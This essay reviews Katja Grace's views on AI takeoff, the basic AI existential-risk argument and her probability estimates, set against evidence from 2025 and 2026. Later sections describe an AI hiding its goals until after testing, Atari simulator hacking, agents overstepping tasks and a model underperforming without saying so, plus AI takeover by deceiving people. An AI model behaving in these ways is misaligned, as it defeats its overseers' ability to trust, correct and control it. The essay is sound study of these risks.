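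A larger problem is that these times depend on how fast AI was improving as well as on how wide the human range is. Grace mentioned that clocks took about 3,000 years to go from the worst human timekeeper to the best, and noted that everything happened more slowly then. Chess programs spent most of their 49 years on computers that were weak by later standards. AI could cross the same range in far less time when progress is faster, so we could learn little from even perfect dates about how long it will take in future.

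### Could AI improve itself explosively?

Filan first asked about self-improvement as a route to a fast takeoff. Grace agreed that AI would help improve AI but said it was already doing so, and that "we're sort of already in an intelligence explosion that's quite slow moving". People throughout the economy use better tools to make better tools, and this rarely runs out of control. Anyone who expects AI to be an exception needs a further reason, ideally a quantitative model, and Grace hadn't seen one.

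Filan suggested that the feedback loop in AI is unusually tight because better AI directly helps AI research. Better bread, by contrast, makes people healthier, and some of them may eventually improve bread. Grace accepted that tighter loops probably go faster, other things being equal. She added that programmers already write software that immediately helps them write better software, "and so far that hasn't been terrifying".

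A simple equation helps to show what they disagreed about. Let A be AI's ability, and let its growth depend on its current level:

dA/dt = c × Aʳ

Here c is a constant and r measures how strongly ability feeds back into progress. If r is 1, ability doubles at regular intervals. If r is below 1, because new ideas get harder to find, each doubling takes longer than the one before, and if r is above 1, each takes less time. With r at 1.5, every doubling takes about 71% as long as the last, so if the first takes a year, all the rest together take another 2.4 years. In reality, something such as chips or electricity would run out first.

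Feedback exists in all three cases, so Grace was right that its existence alone does not imply an explosion. But even the most extreme curve contains no jump, so a history of jumps cannot rule out an explosion. Grace recognised this, telling Filan that a strong intelligence explosion would be too strange to dismiss by pointing to other technologies. She used the history to argue against an explosion out of nowhere, which would first need a jump in AI's usefulness for research. She also thought ordinary feedback might eventually become extremely fast, since economic growth had sped up over the long run until about the 1950s.

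### The leap from apes to humans

Filan's other argument was that humans evolved from apes in little time by evolution's standards, yet achieve vastly more. Intelligence might therefore depend on one fairly simple algorithm, and a researcher who found it could go in a day from an AI that was "10 good" to one that was "800 good".

Grace gave two other explanations. One is that humans may owe their success more to communication and culture, which let them build up knowledge over generations, than to the power of any single brain. In that case, an AI that learned to communicate well would merely share in human knowledge, and would struggle to get ahead of everyone else combined.

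Alternatively, humans may have redirected a skill that had developed gradually for other purposes. Evolution did not select apes for putting up tall buildings, and it isn't clear that a human would beat a gorilla in a jungle fight. Grace imagined a game called "shmess" that is similar to chess. If programmers spent decades improving chess programs and then one of them tried shmess, shmess programs would go from nothing to very good almost at once. Filan objected that the jump would still imply some key insight into shmess. Grace replied that most of the skill would have come from chess, and that someone starting from zero on shmess would have needed about as long as the chess programmers did.

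Both explanations weaken the inference from apes to a simple algorithm, but neither makes a fast takeoff unlikely. Language models have learned from vast amounts of human writing, and companies can run thousands of copies that share what they find, so an AI like that does not have to outdo humanity alone. AI Impacts answered a related argument about copies by noting that a new program usually replaces one that is only slightly worse and just as easy to copy. This is a good reason to doubt that copying would cause a jump, but it does not limit how fast a large group of copies could work.

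The shmess example also implies that progress can jump when people apply an existing skill to a task they had neglected. This has become common in AI, because developers can try a general model on a new task with little extra work. Such a jump is unlikely in AI research, because AI companies have every reason to keep trying their models on it.

### The evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent test scores show progress much faster than anything in AI Impacts' game data. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI, the best score was about 5% when the set launched in July 2025. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that by September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version.

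ARC-AGI-3 tests whether AI can work out unfamiliar environments without instructions. When it launched in March 2026, humans could solve every environment, while leading models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one, according to an ARC Prize statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

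These scores are strong evidence that AI improved quickly, but very weak evidence of a discontinuity. AI Impacts' method needs at least two earlier data points to establish a trend, and a starting and ending score can't show whether progress between them was smooth. Percentages can also exaggerate sudden change, because if most of a test's problems are about equally hard, a modest gain in ability can take a model from solving almost none of them to solving almost all. Scores can also depend heavily on test conditions, as the 30-point gap between the two ARC-AGI-3 setups shows.

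A rise from 0 to 100% on these tests also does not mean that AI has crossed the human range. Nearly everyone would score zero on FrontierMath Tier 4, so its scale starts far above the level of a human beginner. People can solve everything on ARC-AGI-3, so an AI with a low score is worse than most humans, but one with a perfect score is not necessarily better than the best. Both tests cover only a small part of what people can do.

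Mathematics as a whole is a better comparison with chess, though nobody can date AI's progress in it exactly. GPT-3, the model Grace and Filan discussed in 2021, often got long multiplications wrong, and five years later AI was solving famous open problems. By that rough measure, AI crossed most of the human range in mathematics about ten times as fast as it did in chess. Grace was right that earlier crossings had taken decades, but anyone who expected later ones to take as long would have been badly wrong about mathematics.

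By late 2026, AI was also writing most of the code at the leading AI companies and doing a rising share of their research. In July, 1,171 employees of such companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research" and warns that progress may accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They know the work first-hand, but their statement doesn't measure how much AI speeds it up, and says this is hard to predict.

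Grace's missing model would have to estimate that speed-up. AI has become useful for research publicly and over several years, so an intelligence explosion that began now would not come without warning. It could still be very fast, and AI Impacts noted that fast enough growth would look much like a discontinuity to people living through it.

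## How likely did Grace think an AI catastrophe was, and has that view changed?

Grace gave no probability of an existential catastrophe in the 2021 interview. The 5% mentioned there was the median answer of surveyed researchers. She gave her own figure, about 19%, in 2023, and the argument she was examining at the time helps explain it.

As she put it to Filan, the basic argument runs roughly like this:

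1. AI much more capable than any human is possible, and people might build it fairly soon.
2. Such AI would probably have goals.
3. Its goals would probably differ from human goals.
4. Goals that differ from human ones are usually bad for humans.
5. AI that wanted a bad future would get it, either in a sudden takeover or by gradually taking control from people through economic competition or slow theft.

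Grace called this "quite a wild conclusion" and looked for steps in the argument that might fail. Her only objection to "fairly soon" was "maybe not", so her doubts concern the other steps.

### How far above people could AI get?

Nobody can play tic-tac-toe much better than an ordinary adult, because perfect play is easy. Grace wondered how many important tasks are more like tic-tac-toe than they seem. Filan suggested looking at whether people are still improving at a task. People are still learning more mathematics. Skill at conquest does not seem to have levelled off either, since countries still get conquered now and then even though everyone has become better armed and better at resisting.

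Grace agreed that technology had a long way to go, but she said AI would have to compete with people who have calculators and the best available software, including AI tools with no goals of their own. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she wrote that an AI agent that made pictures would have been much faster than an artist of 2015, but hardly faster than an artist with the image generators of late 2022. She expected built-in ability to matter most for small, quick jobs. Someone good at mental arithmetic may buy cheaper groceries, but has no advantage in a large financial decision, because anyone would use a calculator for that.

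### Must capable AI be an agent?

Grace said that people did not seem to know how to describe a goal for AI to maximise without some wild result. Filan gave the example of a harmless request for a burrito. If the AI scores 1 when there is a burrito and 0 when there isn't, its expected score is the probability of a burrito, and raising that from 99% to 99.9% is an improvement. Nothing else counts towards the score, so the AI has a reason to spend any amount of money and effort on making sure there is a burrito.

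Grace doubted whether real systems have to maximise anything. She said that someone can ask for a burrito and get a burrito, and that small pigs "just go about being small pigs". She suggested that strong agency might be hard to build, with each step towards it taking work. Filan replied that AI could still end up far more agent-like than people, with correspondingly greater problems. Grace accepted that, but thought it made the problem a matter of degree, which society's existing defences might be able to handle.

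Filan also thought the way developers make AI would favour agents. Developers search a huge range of possible neural networks for one that does well at a task, rather than writing its behaviour by hand, and an agent is a short program. To play Go, a programmer can tell a computer to try every line of play and pick the best, which takes far less code than listing the right move for every position. Grace answered that the short program is slow to run, so if designers already know what works, they may do better to build it in. She expected many environments to reward a mixture of the two. Filan suspected agent-like networks were also easier to find, which Grace found plausible but had not thought much about.

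According to coherence arguments, AI with some goals will tend to become a stricter agent, because inconsistent preferences lead it to waste resources. For example, a creature might prefer strawberries to blueberries, blueberries to raspberries, and raspberries to strawberries. If it starts with a raspberry, it will pay a cent to swap it for a blueberry, another cent to swap that for a strawberry, and a third to get a raspberry again. It then has the same fruit and three cents less, and its preferences would lead it to repeat the trades.

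Grace objected that calling this a loss already assumes the creature has consistent preferences about money. If it has only a circle of preferences about berries, being poorer might be as good as anything else on the circle. Filan replied that a creature that always prefers more money to less is clearly worse off. That is right, but the argument then has to assume at least one consistent preference.

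Grace granted that people seem to become more coherent over time. She guessed that they notice when two descriptions, such as "the strawberry" and "the expensive one", fit the same option, and then change how they will choose in future. Filan could see how this would bring future choices into line with present ones. He found it harder to see why it would stop someone from choosing strawberries over blueberries but reversing that choice when a banana was also available.

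In the 2022 essay, Grace added that trying to fix circular preferences may fail. Suppose a creature prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If it notices a problem with how it values oranges and decides to value them the same as pears, its preferences are still circular.

The essay also separates two meanings of "goal-directed". A utility maximiser always does whatever scores best on one fixed measure, and many such measures would give it a reason to want control of everything. A weaker system pushes towards a result in familiar circumstances without looking for strange new routes to it. Grace thought buyers would want something in between. In her 2023 talk *Will AI end everything?* she compared it to hiring a wedding planner, who should choose the flowers and music but not try to fix the family's problems to improve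 the seating plan. A commenter on the talk replied that people keep such jobs narrow because they expect the extra help to be bad. If they knew the planner was excellent at everything, they might say "make my life better". The objection is serious because it implies that demand for agency will grow as AI improves.

### Are near misses fatal?

Even if AI has goals, they might be tolerable. Grace told Filan that people's goals vary, and that she wasn't sure another person's utopia would be good for her. If developers tried to give AI her goals and missed slightly, the result might be closer to what she wanted than a stranger's goals are. She thought the misses could be small because face generators almost always produce something that looks like a human face, though Filan had seen bizarre hats and Grace had seen faces that were melting and green.

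She later used the same example against Yudkowsky's claim that human value is "fragile". Yudkowsky had imagined someone who writes down human values, forgets boredom, and gets a future that repeats one excellent moment forever. Grace compared this to a child who draws a face from memory and leaves out the nose, and argued that AI that learns from many examples does not make that sort of mistake.

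Critics answered that a program told to produce the most face-like image possible can produce one that looks much less like a face. AI that pushed nearly correct values to an extreme might go wrong in a similar way. Grace discussed this in *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, a 2023 interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. She thought people would use the version that gave sensible results, but saw the danger if AI escaped their control and did the maximising itself.

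Filan had a different worry, which Grace said seemed like a real problem. Developers choose an AI by how it behaves in testing, and many goals could lead to the same good behaviour there. One such goal is to play nice until it is definitely 2023 and then go wild. An AI with that goal would look exactly right in testing, even though its goal was far from what the developers intended. The example of the faces doesn't address this worry, because people can see a whole picture but a test shows only some of what a goal will lead to.

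Filan added that nobody had seen the most worrying versions of this. AI had cheated at Atari games by hacking the simulator, but no AI had appeared to play Atari normally and then, a month later, started trying to play chess. Grace pointed out that if the problem is a machine pretending to be something it isn't, people will find it hard to tell whether the problem exists.

In the podcast interview she questioned the usual story of how AI would learn to pretend, in which it behaves well in training so that its goals survive. She argued that training alters the network whether the AI behaves well or badly, so the AI would need to know which alterations it preferred. That would take a good understanding of its own workings. She also noticed that language models reasoned better when they wrote out their reasoning, which suggested that they would struggle to run a separate, hidden line of thought.

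### Does competence bring power?

Grace agreed with the last step of the argument, other things being equal, since more competent people tend to gain more. But she thought many other factors affect who gains. The smartest people are not far ahead of everyone else, and those who do best usually also have good connections and luck. People who distrust someone clever may also try to stop them.

Filan thought that very competent people succeed spectacularly far more often than others, and that the gap between AI and people might be more like the gap between people and dogs. "I'm not that good at tricking people and I've tricked dogs," he said. Grace replied that dogs can barely communicate and have few concepts. She said humans can trick humans too, but fooling all of them for a long time is harder, and people often change the rules on the spot when someone finds a loophole. Filan concluded that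 the AI would have to go very quickly from looking harmless to having won. "Or at least very invisibly," said Grace. Neither knew how much intelligence that would take.

In 2022, Grace collected evidence that intelligence may not be an overwhelming advantage. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Elephants are smarter than gnats but don't rule them. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the famously brilliant John von Neumann working on it. This fits her point to Filan that shared knowledge may matter more than any single brain.

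She recognised that AI in large numbers would be different. She guessed that AI would be better than people at absorbing shared knowledge and at coordinating, and thought AI equal to a million human civilisations could probably take over.

She also tried replacing "AI" with "corporation" throughout the argument. Corporations pursue goals, can do far more than one person, and don't quite share human values, yet people don't generally think they will end the world. One reply is that corporations consist of people, who can restrain them. If so, the original argument needs a reason to think nothing similar will restrain AI.

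Filan expected dangerous AI to simply steal things, and thought that developers who could make AI reliably obey the law would have solved most of the problem. Grace was less sure. If AI systems respected property and traded honestly with people, both sides would normally benefit, and humanity could gain more control over its future. Control is different from ownership, since someone alone on Earth with an asteroid approaching owns everything but controls very little. But if the AI systems were better at everything and grew much richer, honest trade could still lead to the loss without extinction that Grace had described. She thought people might then wish they had waited and built something else. Filan replied that it would clearly be better for humans to have that wealth.

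### The numbers Grace gave

Grace wasn't convinced when someone first urged her to work on AI risk in 2008. In her 2022 essay, she concluded that the risk was "a reasonable concern", but she did not see how anyone would come to think it "overwhelmingly likely". Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, argued that earlier work had already answered her points, or that her points disappeared if one changed the argument slightly.

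Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (December 2022) argues that people should consider not building dangerous AI, at least while it is unclear how dangerous it is. This fits well with her earlier essay, since someone unsure about every step of the argument has good reason to want more time.

Grace gave numbers in the 2023 talk. She said she was mostly interested in whether humans or AI would decide the long-term future, which is a wider question than whether everyone dies. Her slides begin with a short version of the argument, that very smart AI will have bad goals and so the future will be bad. She said this did not work, because the rest of the world might still win. So she estimated how much "cognitive labour", or useful thinking, would go towards bad futures.

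She supposed that agents would do 28% of AI's thinking and could use half of their own share for their own ends. An earlier guess in the talk was that they would also control 20% of the thinking done by AI tools. Half of the agents would have bad goals. These figures give

(0.28 × 0.5 + 0.72 × 0.2) × 0.5 ≈ 0.14

or 14% of AI's thinking working towards bad ends. An average like this conceals what matters, which is how often the bad side has more than the good side. For example, the average would be 14% if bad goals got half of the thinking in a quarter of possible futures and 2% in the rest, and only that quarter would be in much danger. Grace's fuller model put bad goals ahead in 27% of cases. She lowered this to about 18%, because AI systems with different bad goals would get in each other's way and because thinking is not the only resource that counts.

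The 18% was for one scenario, in which bad AI agents control the future. She gave 19% for "the overall probability of doom", but told the audience not to listen to it very much because she might change it the next day. That leaves about one percentage point for all other kinds of AI disaster combined, which seems too little, though she may not have worked out the two figures together.

In the podcast interview she again gave a "19% chance of the world being destroyed". She thought her estimate might have risen since she calculated it, but said this "might just be visceral fear". One reason was people's behavior on Twitter. She had usually assumed that people would try to make things go well, but now wondered how many would cause harm for entertainment. She also recalled how slow people had been to wear good masks during the pandemic.

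Nathan Young's *AI Probability Trees* gives a lower figure, 15% by 2040, based on Grace's estimates. She gave a 50% chance of AI that could run a civil service department with a hundredth of the staff. If that happened, she gave a 70% chance that agents would control most AI resources, then a 90% chance that they would achieve their goals, and a 50% chance that most of those resources would serve bad goals. Young multiplied these to get about 16%, then subtracted a little for policies that slow AI down. Grace had first said 25% for bad goals but doubled it because the results looked too low to her, so the total partly reflects what she already expected.

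The difference between 19% and 15% is no sign that she had become more hopeful, because only one of the estimates has a deadline and both depend on rough guesses. Figures of this size have since become familiar to the public. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes a panic after millions of people learned that leading AI researchers gave odds of 10%, 20% or sometimes far more.

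One argument in Grace and Young's *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (2024), as AI Impacts summarises it, is that people who agree about what is good in today's world might, with far more power, choose futures that others would find catastrophic. This could happen even if AI had no bad goals. A counterargument on the same page is that this applies to anything that empowers people. The argument builds on the doubt Grace had expressed to Filan about other people's utopias. In 2021 that doubt made AI with slightly wrong goals seem less alarming, but it is also a reason to worry about AI that does exactly what people tell it to do.

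In May 2026, Grace published *Understand why AI is a doom-risk in 39 captivating minutes*, a post recommending journalist Ben Bradford's podcast version of what she called "my case for AI x-risk". She was "thrilled" with it and had long wanted more good short accounts of the danger. Texas Public Radio's *A new NPR Network podcast asks the big question* (2026) lists the series' AI episode as "Let's Design the AI That Kills Us All". Grace gave no probability of catastrophe in her post.

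Grace's 2022 essay and 2026 post differ mostly in emphasis, though someone who read only those two might think she had changed sides. She already thought the risk was a reasonable concern when she was listing holes in the argument, and 19% is compatible with that. The only change of belief she reported is the possible rise in 2023, and she was not sure it was more than a feeling.

### How the doubts look in 2026

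For each doubt in the 2022 essay, Grace described what the world might look like if she was right. If the forces pushing towards agents were weak, people would mostly want systems like GPT or DALL-E, which turn an input into an output without pursuing a goal. If people with tools could keep up with agents, tools would do most of the large, important tasks, such as advanced science. These two doubts have weakened the most, because by late 2026 AI agents were in wide use and had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Her point about utility maximisers has held up better, because an agent can make plans and carry out a job without wanting to control everything.

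Mathematics has also turned out to allow performance well above the human level, at least in solving problems. This is little evidence that the same is true of persuasion or politics, which matter more for taking power.

The evidence on values is split. Language models are good at working out what people mean, as Grace's example of the faces would suggest, but AI can understand what people want without caring about it. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026, most of them from May or June. In November OpenAI also reported that a model had underperformed on some work without saying so. That is closer to the hidden problems Filan said nobody had seen in 2021 than the Atari cheating was.

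Such cases count against the hope that developers basically get what they train for, but they are much weaker evidence about catastrophe. Nineteen cases don't give a failure rate without a count of the tasks the agents did properly. An agent that oversteps during a job may have no long-term aim, and if its developer catches it, the case doesn't show that it could keep power against people trying to stop it. The cases also can't show that the danger is small, because they include only behaviour that somebody noticed.

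Grace thought AI might gain power slowly for two reasons. She expected people to distrust it and to prefer humans with tools wherever trust mattered, but distrust seems to be holding AI back less than she hoped, since the leading AI companies now let AI write most of their code. She also expected AI's owners to keep what it earned, and they still do. But owners can lose control even if they keep the money. She gave Young the example of an AI that manages a company's marketing well but somewhat dishonestly. The company might prefer not to use it, but if its competitors do, it has little choice.
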